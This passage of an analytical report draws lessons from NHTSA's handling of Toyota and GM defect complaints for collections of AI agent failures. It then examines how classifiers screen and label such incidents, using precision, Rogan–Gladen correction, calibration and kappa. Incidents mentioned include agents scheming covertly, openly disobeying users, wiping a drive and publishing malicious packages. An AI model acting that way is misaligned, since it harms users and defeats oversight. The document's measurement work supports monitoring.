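Old incidents explain only part of the peak, though. The 3,054 Toyota complaints in NHTSA's main analysis arrived at about 8 a month before the recall and more than 400 a month after it. If the table's shares of 64% and 42% apply to these complaints, those about incidents less than a month old rose from about 5 a month to about 180. Drivers probably would not have reported most of these incidents in a quieter year, since the cars on the road were largely the same ones as before the crash.

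An analyst can try to avoid the effects of publicity by using only complaints made before it began. Quality Control Systems Corp. (2010), a consultancy, compared complaints about Toyotas with and without electronic throttles up to 24 August 2009. This cutoff excludes the peak after the San Diego crash but includes an earlier jump in March 2004, when NHTSA opened a widely reported investigation into electronic throttles. That publicity may have encouraged complaints from owners of cars with electronic throttles more than from other owners.

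### What the inquiries into Toyota found

The publicity was about a real danger. NHTSA confirmed two mechanical defects, floor mats that trapped pedals and pedals that stuck, and Toyota recalled more than seven million vehicles in all. Many people suspected that the electronic throttle was a third cause, so NHTSA asked NASA to examine it.

NASA's engineers found no electronic fault likely to explain the powerful accelerations owners described. In theory, two faults in the pedal sensors could together open the throttle. If such pairs had caused the accelerations, single faults would have been far more common and would have shown up in warranty repairs, but the engineers found too few single faults there. They also cautioned that no practical amount of testing can guarantee that software has no faults. The National Academies committee judged that NHTSA was justified in closing its inquiry into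 the electronics.

Investigators also checked drivers' accounts against event data recorders, which store a car's speed and pedal use in the seconds around a crash. In 2010, NHTSA inspected 58 crashed Toyotas in which someone had reported or suspected unintended acceleration. Six had no usable recording, 12 did not involve unintended acceleration, and one had a trapped pedal. In the other 39, the agency believes the driver most likely pressed the wrong pedal. The recorders in 29 of those cars showed no braking, although drivers in such cases commonly insist that they braked. NHTSA chose crashes with accessible recorders, so these proportions may not hold for complaints in general.

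The database had no code for unintended acceleration, so NHTSA staff searched for the complaints by keyword. The search returned 19,269 of 426,911 complaints, and staff discarded about 41% of these as irrelevant after reading them. A second search by component code, which concentrated on the Toyota Camry, found 146 relevant complaints beyond the 958 they already had. The keyword search had therefore missed at least 13% of the relevant Camry complaints.

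By reading the complaints, staff could also separate trapped pedals from probable driver error. Drivers who press the wrong pedal usually report a sudden surge while braking at low speed, often in a car park, whereas drivers with a trapped pedal report that the car kept accelerating after they deliberately sped up. The table shows how common each description was in complaints about three generations of the Camry.

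| What the driver was doing | 1998–2001 models (110 complaints) | 2002–2006 models (544) | 2007–2010 models (304) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking at under 15 mph | 48% | 69% | 25% |
| Releasing the accelerator at road speed | 12% | 3% | 23% |

From the second generation to the third, total complaints fell from 544 to 304, partly because the newer cars had been on the road for less time. But complaints that matched a trapped pedal rose from about 16 to about 70. Anyone who watched only the total would have missed the defect. Publicity about floor mats may have inflated the 70, but NHTSA had noticed the pattern in 2007, well before the peak, in the five complaints that led to its first floor-mat investigation.

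### General Motors' ignition switch

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and several other General Motors (GM) cars could slip out of the "run" position if the driver's knee knocked the keys. This shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014. By June 2015, its compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths.

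A driver had described the problem to NHTSA in September 2003, reporting that a knee against the keys had shut off the engine of a Saturn Ion three times, twice at 65 miles per hour. Between January 2003 and the recall, the agency received 9,266 complaints of all kinds about the recalled models.

Staff gave most complaints very little attention. At the time of the DOT Office of Inspector General's audit, one employee did the first screening of about 330 complaints a day and spent roughly half his time on other work. In an eight-hour day, that leaves about 44 seconds per complaint. He passed about 10% of all complaints to eight specialist screeners. In roughly the last year before the GM recall, 926 complaints arrived about the recalled cars, and he passed on only 27 (3%). Eleven of those 27 described front air bags that had failed to deploy, but the specialists took none of the 11 further,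 leaving notes such as "no actionable trend indicated".

The categories made the pattern harder to see. Owners chose from 18 parts, and the first screener estimated that 50–75% of complaints named the wrong one. Manufacturers, which must also report possible defects to NHTSA, had 24 codes for vehicles that may contain more than 15,000 components. The auditors found documents about the ignition switch under several unrelated codes.

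| Document | What it described | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's complaint, September 2003 | Knee hit the keys and the engine shut off | "Unknown or Other" and headlight switch |
| GM employee's report, March 2005 | Knee hit the key holder and the car stalled | Engine and engine cooling |
| GM service bulletin, filed February 2007 | Key turned by accident and electrical systems failed | Steering |
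| GM employee's report, May 2007 | Knee hit the key ring and the ignition turned off | Electrical |
| GM's report on a fatal crash | Police linked the switch to the air bags' failure | None of the listed systems |

NHTSA's contractors had coded the owner's complaint, and GM had coded the rest.

Suppose each code normally receives 100 reports a month, give or take about 10 by chance, and a new defect adds 50. If all 50 go under one code, its count jumps to 150, far outside the normal range. If they are spread evenly over five codes, each count rises only to 110, which gives nobody a reason to investigate.

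Even perfect coding would have left stalled engines and failed air bags in separate categories, although the danger lay in the connection between them. GM's own engineers had missed that connection. GM asked the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why the recall took so long. His *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) found that staff had not understood that a switch out of position also disabled the air bags. They therefore treated the stalls as a "customer convenience" issue, according to GM Authority (2014).

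The same gap undermined NHTSA's comparison of complaint rates. In November 2007, a panel considered whether to investigate the air bags in the Cobalt and the Ion. One investigator argued against it because the rate of complaints about air bags that failed to deploy was about the same as for similar cars. That rate did not include complaints about stalls. The panel decided not to investigate.

Manufacturers' mandatory reports gave a clearer warning than owners' complaints. In 2011, NHTSA staff analysed 22 models with possible air bag problems. The Cobalt ranked 15th by consumer complaints, but 4th by deaths and 2nd by injuries in the manufacturers' reports. Only 3 of the 9,266 complaints about the recalled cars mentioned a death, compared with about 90 of GM's reports. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* calls GM's death and injury reports its biggest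 source of information on the defect, and criticises Valukas for ignoring them.

But mandatory reports are reliable only if companies file them fully and accurately. NHTSA relied on what the director of its defects office called the "honor system", and one manufacturer left out about 1,700 death and injury claims. Some companies wrote "strange odor" in their reports to avoid the word "fire". NHTSA missed other reports because it filtered them with text-analysis software that couldn't read the newer Microsoft Word format GM began using in 2012. As a result, staff reviewed only 1 of 13 air bag reports that the auditors later judged might involve the switch, and they did not notice the format problem until after the recall.

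MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) describes how a Wisconsin state trooper named Young used five complaints to connect the ignition switch to the air bags' failure to deploy in a 2006 Cobalt crash that killed two teenage girls. He found the car's switch in the "accessory" position, then searched NHTSA's public complaints and found five about Cobalts that had stalled while moving. Three of the complaints mentioned a leg touching the ignition or key chain. Both GM and NHTSA had his report in 2007.

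NHTSA agreed to all 17 of the audit's recommendations. The defects office had 41 people according to the audit, and NHTSA says it now has more than 90. But a later audit of investigations from 2018 to 2021 found that the agency routinely missed its deadlines and did not document its work consistently, according to Motor1's *Feds fault NHTSA on deadline failures*.

### Mandatory crash reports for automated vehicles

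Since 2021, NHTSA has also required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, or "Level 2" driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human supervises. A crash qualifies if the system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements*. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* adds air bag deployment to the list. Companies have five days to report the more serious crashes and must report other automated-vehicle crashes monthly, according to NHTSA.

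The 30-second window means that a company can't avoid reporting a crash just because the system switched itself off, or the driver took over, shortly before impact. Collections of agent failures need a similar rule. If a user stops an agent halfway through a bad command and then makes the damage worse while trying to repair it, the compilers have to decide whether the agent was involved.

NHTSA relaxed the order from 16 June 2025. Companies no longer have to report some minor crashes of automated vehicles, according to the Automotive Service Association's *Federal government announces less stringent rules for autonomous vehicles* (2025). The law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* says the change eased the order significantly but kept its basic structure. A fall in reported crashes that June could therefore reflect the new rules alone. The order was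 due to expire in April 2026. NHTSA planned to replace it with a permanent rule and took public comments on extending the order until 25 June 2026. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supported continued mandatory reporting.

Even when companies are legally required to report crashes, comparisons between them can mislead. The five-day deadline starts when a company receives notice of a crash, and companies differ in how they find out. Suppose two manufacturers' driver-assistance systems are each involved in 100 qualifying crashes. The first manufacturer's cars transmit crash data automatically, so it reports all 100. The second hears about crashes only from customers, police and lawyers, so it learns of 40. The second manufacturer would appear much safer only because its cars don't transmit crash data.

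NHTSA says some companies have classified Level 2 driver assistance systems as automated driving systems, or the reverse, and it is working with them to correct the records. Crash rates for driver assistance are also hard to calculate, because they require the number of miles driven with the system on. California collects mileage for test vehicles, but manufacturers are best placed to supply this figure.

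### What agent collections could adopt

The Camry comparison worked because every complaint gave a model year. A report about an agent would need to give the agent, its underlying model, the version of each and the date of the failure. Developers could have their software add these details to bug reports automatically.

Developers could also publish the number of sessions for each version, much as NHTSA gets vehicle counts from carmakers' production figures. As with the Audi, a lower complaint rate for a new version would indicate a safer product only if its users were as likely to complain as users of the old one.

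Following up with complainants takes more work but is feasible. NHTSA staff tried to follow up 488 of 848 complaints about Camrys with electronic throttles and spoke to the complainant in 357 cases. Reward Hacking in the Wild could add a survey of a random sample of the GitHub users whose posts it includes, asking what instructions the agent had, whether the user had approved the command and whether the lost files turned up later.

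An agent's logs are its closest equivalent to a car's event data recorder. A user may sincerely believe that an agent deleted a folder without permission, just as drivers do when they say they braked, and a record of commands and approvals could show whether the user is right. Logs will help only if the agent's software kept them and the user is willing to share them, much as recorders helped only with crashes severe enough to trigger them.

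Many posts mention when a failure happened, and compilers could record that date in a separate field without help from developers or users. They could then run NHTSA's check on the age of incidents. If a burst of posts after a news story mostly described failures from earlier months, it would be poor evidence that agents had become worse.

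## How the screening classifier decides what counts as an incident

In most collections of agent failures, a language model decides which posts deserve a closer look. At NHTSA, one employee made that decision, with about 44 seconds per complaint. Incidents are rare among the posts the model reads, so even if it wrongly flags only a tiny fraction of the other posts, those errors can make up a large part of the final count.

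### From 3.4 million posts to 895

The Loss of Control Observatory has published its method in the most detail. Shaffer Shane and colleagues narrowed down posts from X in three steps.

| Step | Posts left | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword query | 3,391,950 | – |
| Cheap model, told to favour recall | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, score of 5 or more | 895 | 0.49% |

The query returned many irrelevant posts because its terms include common words such as "plan", "problem" and "feedback". A fast, cheap model then rated each post's signal as none, low, medium or high. The researchers told it to choose the higher rating when in doubt, since they could tolerate false positives at this stage. Their description of the posts that passed repeats the wording of the "high" rating, so posts rated "medium" were apparently excluded.

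Claude Opus 4.6 read the remaining posts, including any images, and scored each from 0 to 9. The table condenses the rubric.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | Irrelevant, a joke or clearly an ordinary error |
| 2 | A claim without evidence |
| 3–4 | Some evidence, but an innocent explanation remains plausible |
| 5 | Clear evidence, with scheming-related behaviour the likelier explanation, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or there are doubts about credibility |
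| 6 | Strong evidence of behaviour that is limited in scope |
| 7–8 | Strong evidence that would concern a sceptical expert |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour |

A post can qualify by showing either misalignment or covertness, so an agent that openly disobeys its user counts even if it hides nothing.

The researchers told the model to be conservative and to pick the lower score when two seemed plausible. They also listed types of post that it had often misclassified in testing, including complaints about political bias, refusals that the developer intended, jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model break its rules) and long role-plays about machine consciousness.

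These instructions probably removed many false positives, but they don't show how many remained. The model also didn't always follow them. Under the prompt, a post without a transcript should score 0, yet one published incident, in which an agent released malicious software packages, had no transcript. The researchers call it a rare case and think the report is authentic.

### Why rare events make precision fragile

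*Sensitivity* (Se) is the share of genuine cases that a classifier accepts, and *specificity* (Sp) is the share of non-cases that it rejects. The false positive rate is 1 − Sp. *Precision* is the share of accepted cases that are genuine. It also depends on π, the share of genuine cases among everything the classifier reads. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the standard formula:

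precision = Se · π / [Se · π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π)]

The table applies the formula to a classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.8%.

| Genuine posts among those screened | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 98% |
| 1% | 80% |
| 0.1% | 29% |

The classifier is equally good in every row. Precision falls because non-cases increasingly outnumber genuine cases, until the tiny share of non-cases that the classifier wrongly accepts makes up most of what it accepts.

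Pinterest has this problem when it estimates how many views go to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that if 0.1% of views are violations, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. So they tune their prompts mainly to reduce false positives.

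In the observatory's data, a false positive rate of 0.2% would account for about 365 of the 895 accepted posts. If all 895 were false positives, the classifier's precision would be zero, but its specificity would still be 99.5% because it would have correctly rejected the other 182,525 posts.

Language models often have much higher false positive rates than this. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Anthropic's Haiku model labelled 1.25 million comments on news articles and flagged 18.8% of the comments that human raters did not consider toxic. Opus 4.6 must have been far stricter with the observatory's posts, since it accepted fewer than 1 in 200 of them. But nobody has measured its false positive rate, which could have been 0.01% or 0.4%.

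### Correcting the count

If researchers know a classifier's sensitivity and specificity, they can estimate the true share of genuine cases. The share that the classifier accepts, q, consists of the genuine cases it catches and the non-cases it lets through:

q = Se · π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π)

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives in the same way:

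π = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Epidemiologists have used the Rogan–Gladen estimator since 1978 to correct the results of imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for studies that use a language model as the judge.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues don't report the classifier's sensitivity (Se) or specificity (Sp), so the values used here, 0.8 and 0.998, are assumptions. With q = 0.488%, they give π = 0.00288/0.798, or 0.361%, which is about 662 genuine posts among the 183,420.

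| | Genuine | Not genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 530 | 365 | 895 |
| Rejected | 132 | 182,393 | 182,525 |
| Total | 662 | 182,758 | 183,420 |

Precision would then be 59%, and the count of 895 would be about a third too high. Other assumptions give very different results.

| Assumed false positive rate | Precision | Genuine posts if Se = 0.8 | Genuine posts if Se = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
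| 0.01% | 98% | 1,096 | 1,754 |
| 0.1% | 80% | 891 | 1,426 |
| 0.2% | 59% | 662 | 1,061 |
| 0.4% | 18% | 203 | 325 |

Precision depends almost entirely on the false positive rate, but the estimated number of genuine posts also depends heavily on sensitivity. If the false positive rate were 0.2% and the sensitivity 0.5, 41% of the 895 accepted posts would be false, but 895 would still be too low a count because the classifier would have missed half of the genuine posts.

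The false positive rate cannot be 0.5%, because that would produce 917 false positives and the model accepted only 895 posts. The formula would then give a negative number of genuine posts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar, sets negative results to zero. The measured specificity in that study was 96.8%, so any observed share below 3.2% becomes zero.

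The monthly figures suggest a tighter upper limit on the false positive rate. In the first month, only about 0.2% of the scored posts reached a 5, so the false positive rate that month can't have been much above 0.2%. If the rate stayed constant, precision for the whole period can't have been much below 59%. But the rate may have risen, because posts about ordinary agent errors probably became more common as agents became more popular, and these are easier to mistake for scheming than jokes or advertisements are.

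The correction covers only the posts that Opus 4.6 scored. The cheap model had already rejected about 3.2 million others, and the paper does not report how many of those were genuine. An instruction to favour recall makes wrong rejections less likely, but if 1 in 10,000 of the rejected posts was genuine, another 321 genuine posts were lost.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that screened the work of customer-facing agents and caught only about 20% of the known failure patterns. At that sensitivity, a reported defect rate of 10% would imply a true rate of roughly 29–56%. In one batch the model flagged nothing, so no correction can recover the true rate for that batch.

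A false positive for scheming may still be a real failure. Dobi and colleagues find that their false positives are rarely harmless content and usually come close to breaking the rules. Similarly, the Antigravity case, in which the agent wiped a user's drive, belongs in a collection of destructive failures even if it wasn't scheming. The observatory's precision is therefore probably higher for harmful or unwanted agent behaviour than for scheming-related behaviour.

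### Why a test on 52 posts cannot settle it

Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested their scoring on 52 posts that two experts had also scored. They chose posts that included examples of each behaviour and some that showed none. Such a test can show whether the model broadly agrees with experts, but it can't detect a false positive rate of 0.2%.

If a classifier has a false positive rate of f, the chance that it makes no errors on n non-cases is (1 − f)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, which is the upper limit given by the rule of three. Even if all 52 posts had been non-cases and the model had rejected every one, the limit would be 3/52, or 5.8%. At that rate, the model would have wrongly accepted more than 10,000 posts. Showing that the rate is below 0.2% would take about 1,500 non-cases with no errors.

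In an example from Lee and colleagues, a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 and accepts 30% of answers. About 200 human-labelled examples are then enough for a confidence interval 10 percentage points wide. An interval that wide may be acceptable for a benchmark score, but the share of genuine posts in the observatory's pool is almost certainly below 1%.

Hand-picked test sets can also be easier than the real data. *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (Dunivin, Noori and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to label 3,149 emails from an open-source software foundation with six categories. On a test set of 120 emails with extra positive examples, GPT-4o's F1 scores, which combine precision and sensitivity, ranged from 0.74 to 1.00. One of the researchers then checked a random 60 accepted emails per category, and 8% to 54% were false positives, depending on the category.

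Many of the errors came from emails that debated a criterion instead of applying it. Posts on X that argue about whether agents scheme could cause the same mistake. Dunivin and colleagues reduced the errors by having the model re-read each accepted email and its own reasons for accepting it, with a list of common mistakes to look for. F1 rose by 0.04 to 0.25. The observatory could do the same by re-checking only 895 posts.

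### What an audit would cost

Reading the accepted posts is the easiest way to measure precision, and it requires no estimate of specificity. The table shows rough costs for one reader who spends two minutes on each post and earns $40 an hour; a second reader would double them.

| Audit | Posts | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accepted posts | 895 | 30 | $1,200 |
| Rejected posts, chosen at random | 27,700 | 920 | $37,000 |
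| Rejected posts that scored 3 or 4 | 400 | 13 | $530 |

A random 200 of the accepted posts would be enough to estimate precision to within about 7 percentage points, in less than seven hours.

Sensitivity takes much more work to measure because missed posts are so rare. Under the earlier assumptions, only 132 of the 182,525 rejected posts are genuine, so someone would have to read about 27,700 rejected posts to find 20 genuine ones.

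Sampling the near misses more heavily takes less reading. Suppose that 2,000 rejected posts scored 3 or 4 and that they included 100 of the 132 missed posts. Reading 400 of the 2,000 would turn up about 20 missed posts, and the auditor could scale up the result because the sampling rate is known. Pinterest samples in much the same way. Dobi and colleagues report that choosing more of the content that another model scored as risky raised the share of violations in their samples 6- to 11-fold, and that reweighting keeps the estimates unbiased.

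The 32 genuine posts with very low scores would still be hard to count. If an auditor read 1,500 low-scoring posts and found no genuine ones, the rule of three would put the 95% upper limit at about 360 genuine posts among the rest.

Dobi and colleagues normally publish uncorrected figures, but apply the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share. For the observatory, that threshold would be 0.05%, or about 90 false posts. An audit of the accepted posts could easily show whether the observatory has reached it.

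### Moving the cut

The observatory's count depends heavily on its choice of 5 as the minimum score, because most incidents only just reached it. The table shows how many would remain if the minimum were higher.

| Minimum score | Incidents |
|---|---|
| 5 | 698 |
| 6 | 182 |
| 7 | 30 |
| 8 | 1 |

Raising the cutoff from 5 to 6 would remove 74% of the incidents. Lowering it to 4 would add an unknown number, because the paper gives counts only for scores of 5 and above. The difference between a 4 and a 5 is largely whether an innocent explanation is still plausible or is less plausible than the alternative, and two careful people could easily disagree about that. If a slightly more lenient model gave a 5 to 0.5% of the rejected posts, the number of accepted posts would double.

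A higher cutoff usually improves precision but lowers sensitivity. Here it would also remove well-documented incidents, because the score combines the strength of the evidence with the seriousness of the behaviour. A post with a clear transcript of a minor act of disobedience may score 5, the same as a post with a partial screenshot of more serious behaviour. The model also records the type of evidence and the level of harm separately for each post, so the observatory could count all the incidents with a full transcript, however minor.

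### A confidence of at least 0.9

Reward Hacking in the Wild publishes only reports with a confidence of at least 0.9. If this is the classifier's own confidence and it is well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, then at most about 360 of the 3,607 published answers are wrong. Neither the home page nor the compilers' essay gives an error rate to check this against.

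Language models tend to be overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models stated an average confidence of 88% but were right 79% of the time. They were underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones. They were also overconfident when judging whether a given answer was correct, which resembles screening more than answering a question does. These models were already old by the end of 2026.

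More recent models vary considerably. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100, with the evidence either easy to find or buried. The table covers only answers with a confidence rating of 90 or higher.

| Model and evidence | Answers | Average stated confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, easy to find | 97 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
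| Fable 5, buried | 81 | 93.5% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, easy to find | 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, buried | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% |

A confidence threshold of 0.9 would work roughly as intended with Fable 5. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it would remove very few answers, because the model gave almost all of them a confidence of 0.9 or more. Nearly a fifth of the remaining answers would be wrong.

Selecting cases by a model's confidence can make overconfidence worse, because it favours cases in which that confidence is too high. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical problems for which it estimated at least a 50% chance of success. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, but it resolved 10.3% of the problems. Labelling a bug report is far easier than resolving an open problem, so the gap between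 confidence and accuracy is probably much smaller in Reward Hacking in the Wild.

Even a poorly calibrated threshold can help if the model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. This ability is called discrimination. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that calibration doesn't guarantee discrimination. A model that is right 80% of the time and always gives 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for filtering.

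Some evidence suggests that language models label more accurately when they are more confident. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), a model compared stories and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It agreed with human annotators 92.8% of the time when it chose 5, but only at about chance level when it chose 2 or 3. The reports that Reward Hacking in the Wild published are therefore probably more accurate than those it left out.

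The classifier's confidence score may measure how clearly a report is written. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026) used a model to predict people's ratings of an experience from their written comments. The model's high-confidence predictions were much more accurate than its others, and its confidence mostly reflected how clearly the text pointed to one rating. But the clarity of an incident report doesn't show whether the failure it describes happened.

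The confidence figure also depends on the model and the prompt. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated, so a 0.9 from a more accurate classifier would not necessarily be more trustworthy. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that rewording the request for a confidence figure can change the figure, though larger models were more stable. If the compilers changed the model or the prompt, the same threshold could let through a different set of reports.

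A model's confidence can also overstate the chance that a post is genuine when genuine incidents are rare. Suppose a model assigns its confidence as if half of all posts were genuine. A confidence of 0.9 then means that the evidence is nine times as likely to appear in a genuine post as in any other. The real chance that the post is genuine is 50% if only 10% of all posts are genuine, and about 8% if only 1% are.

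The compilers could publish each report's confidence and the number of reports below 0.9, so that readers could see how the totals change with the threshold. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) argues that keeping a model's probabilities, instead of only its top category, improves later statistical analysis. The compilers would also need to check some reports by hand to estimate precision. If they read a random 200 of the 3,607 and found 170 correct, the estimate would be 85%, give or take 5 percentage points.

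### What people exclude when they read the records

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) excluded 27% of their candidate records after checking them by hand. They started with 3,754 records from the AI Incident Database and a similar repository, AIAAIC. They retrieved possible agent failures by searching for 98 agent products, the tag "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". Removing duplicates left 950 records. Two of the researchers checked these against the linked news reports and excluded 255.

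| Reason for exclusion | Records |
|---|---|
| The subject was not an agent | 135 |
| The agent caused no actual failure or harm | 52 |
| The failure did not arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it | 68 |

Most of the excluded records described something outside the study's scope. Only 52 of the 950 records, or about 5%, were excluded because the agent had caused no failure or harm. That share might well be higher among unedited posts, since editors had already accepted every record in the two databases. If people read the 3,607 reports in Reward Hacking in the Wild and excluded the same share, 27%, about 2,640 would remain, but the share they would actually exclude could be much higher or lower.

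Wang and colleagues also read a random 280 of the 2,775 records their search had not retrieved, and found that 23 (8.2%) belonged in the study. That implies the search missed about 230 records in total, with a margin of error of roughly 90. A sample of 280 was large enough because missed records were over a hundred times as common here as in the hypothetical audit of the observatory's rejected posts.

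By this estimate, the two databases held about 920 relevant records. The search retrieved 950, which was close only because the 255 irrelevant records it included roughly offset the 230 relevant ones it missed.

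## How reliable language models are as labellers

A report that passes screening needs a category and often a severity rating, and in most collections a language model assigns both. These labels are hard to check because experts often disagree about them, so the usual test is whether a model agrees with experts about as much as experts agree with each other.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is misleading when a label is rare. If two people read the same 1,000 reports and each mark 20 as describing a hidden backdoor, they agree on 98% of the reports even if they marked only 10 of the same ones.

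| | Second person marks it | Second person doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person marks it | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| First person doesn't | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The two labellers agree on 980 of the 1,000 reports, or 98%, even though each rejects half of the reports the other marked as backdoors. If each had marked 20 reports at random, they would still have agreed on about 96%, because both would have left nearly every report unmarked.

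Kappa removes the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. In the example, p_e is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9608, so kappa is 0.0192/0.0392, or 0.49. If each person had marked 500 reports and they had still agreed on 98%, kappa would have been 0.96.

For ordered scales such as severity, a near miss matters less than a large disagreement. Quadratic weighted kappa allows for this by squaring the distance between the two ratings:

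κ_w = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average squared difference between two people's ratings of the same report, and D_e is the average squared difference expected if their ratings were paired at random. Suppose two people rate ten reports from 1 to 5 and agree on eight, and D_e is 2. If they are one point apart on the other two reports, D_o is 0.2 and the weighted kappa is 0.9. If they are three points apart, D_o is 1.8 and the weighted kappa falls to 0.1, although raw agreement is 80% in both cases.

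By a common convention, a kappa above 0.2 is "fair", above 0.4 "moderate", above 0.6 "substantial" and above 0.8 "almost perfect". These words can mislead, because kappa also depends on how much the rated reports vary in severity. If two raters have a D_o of 1 on reports that span the whole scale, D_e might be 4 and the weighted kappa 0.75. On reports that are nearly all mild, D_e might be 1.5, and the same D_o would give a kappa of only 0.33. Reward Hacking in the Wild is closer to the second case, with 79% of its reports rated negligible or minor.

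### The MIT pilot

Early spot checks suggested that the language model behind MIT's AI Incident Tracker made labelling mistakes. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) estimated from these checks that the model gave about 20% of incidents a severity rating one or two points away from a human reader's.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more careful test on 10 incidents. The researchers chose one incident from each of the seven domains in MIT's list of AI risks, plus another from each of the three most common domains. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately read the raw reports and labelled them under the same instructions as the eight models being tested. The reviewers then discussed their disagreements and produced consensus labels, which the researchers compared with the models' labels.

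| Taxonomy | What it records | Models' results with the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | How serious each of 10 types of harm was | Several matched or beat the human baseline |
| EU AI Act risk level | The legal risk tier, from minimal to unacceptable | Four of the eight scored below zero |
| Causal | Three ratings, including the stage of the AI's life cycle and whether the harm was intentional | All eight beat the baseline |
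| Domain | One of 7 broad risk categories | Most were close to the baseline |
| Subdomain | One of 24 narrower categories | Those that fell short did so by about one incident |

The human baseline is the agreement between the two reviewers before their discussion. Their weighted kappa was 0.56 on the EU AI Act risk level but only 0.31 on harm severity, so a model could match the reviewers on severity and still disagree a lot with the consensus. The low severity figure may partly reflect a narrow range of ratings, since most incidents probably involve only a few of the ten types of harm.

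Four models (Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B) scored below zero on the risk level, which means their ratings agreed with the consensus less than random ratings would have. The errors had no strong direction, with 43% too high and 57% too low.

The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations for the risk levels they assigned, especially where those levels differed from the consensus, and propose five clarifications to the prompt. They tested each clarification separately and all five together. With the combined prompt, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human baseline on all five taxonomies.

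That result probably overstates how well the new prompt works, because the researchers tuned it on the same ten incidents they used to test it. If six prompts each labelled 60% of incidents correctly in the long run, and their results were independent, there would be a 67% chance that at least one would get eight or more of the ten right. The chance would be lower if the prompts tended to fail on the same incidents, as they probably would. MIT plans to test the prompt on a separate set of human-reviewed incidents.

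Ten incidents also leave a wide margin of error. If a model matches the consensus on eight of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its long-run match rate is about 44% to 97%. The pilot is therefore weak evidence for MIT's conclusion that the models are about as accurate as its human reviewers, though it is good evidence that the original prompt worked poorly for the EU AI Act.

The researchers also ran each model three times on the same incidents to measure its *self-consistency*, meaning how often it gave the same answer. Averaged across the five taxonomies, self-consistency ranged from 69% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Opus 4.6.

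### The Loss of Control Observatory's check

In CLTR's larger test for the observatory, two experts scored 52 posts, and nine models scored each post three times. Shaffer Shane and colleagues averaged the two experts' scores to get a consensus score. If the experts differed by more than two points, they discussed the post and agreed on a score.

| | MIT pilot | CLTR check |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 10 incidents | 52 posts |
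| Agreement between the two people (weighted kappa) | 0.31 on harm severity, 0.56 on EU AI Act risk level | 0.70 |
| Models tested | 8 | 9 |
| Best result against the human consensus | Matched or beat the human baseline on all five taxonomies, after prompt revision | 0.77 |
| Self-consistency | 69–94% identical answers | Weighted kappa of 0.81–0.98 |

The best model, Opus 4.6, scored 0.77 against the consensus, while the two experts scored 0.70 against each other. This doesn't show that the model was better than an expert, because averaging two people's scores cancels some of their individual errors and makes the consensus easier to agree with than either person. If the experts' errors were independent and equally large, a third expert of the same quality would score about 0.76 against the average of the first two, which is close to Opus 4.6's score.

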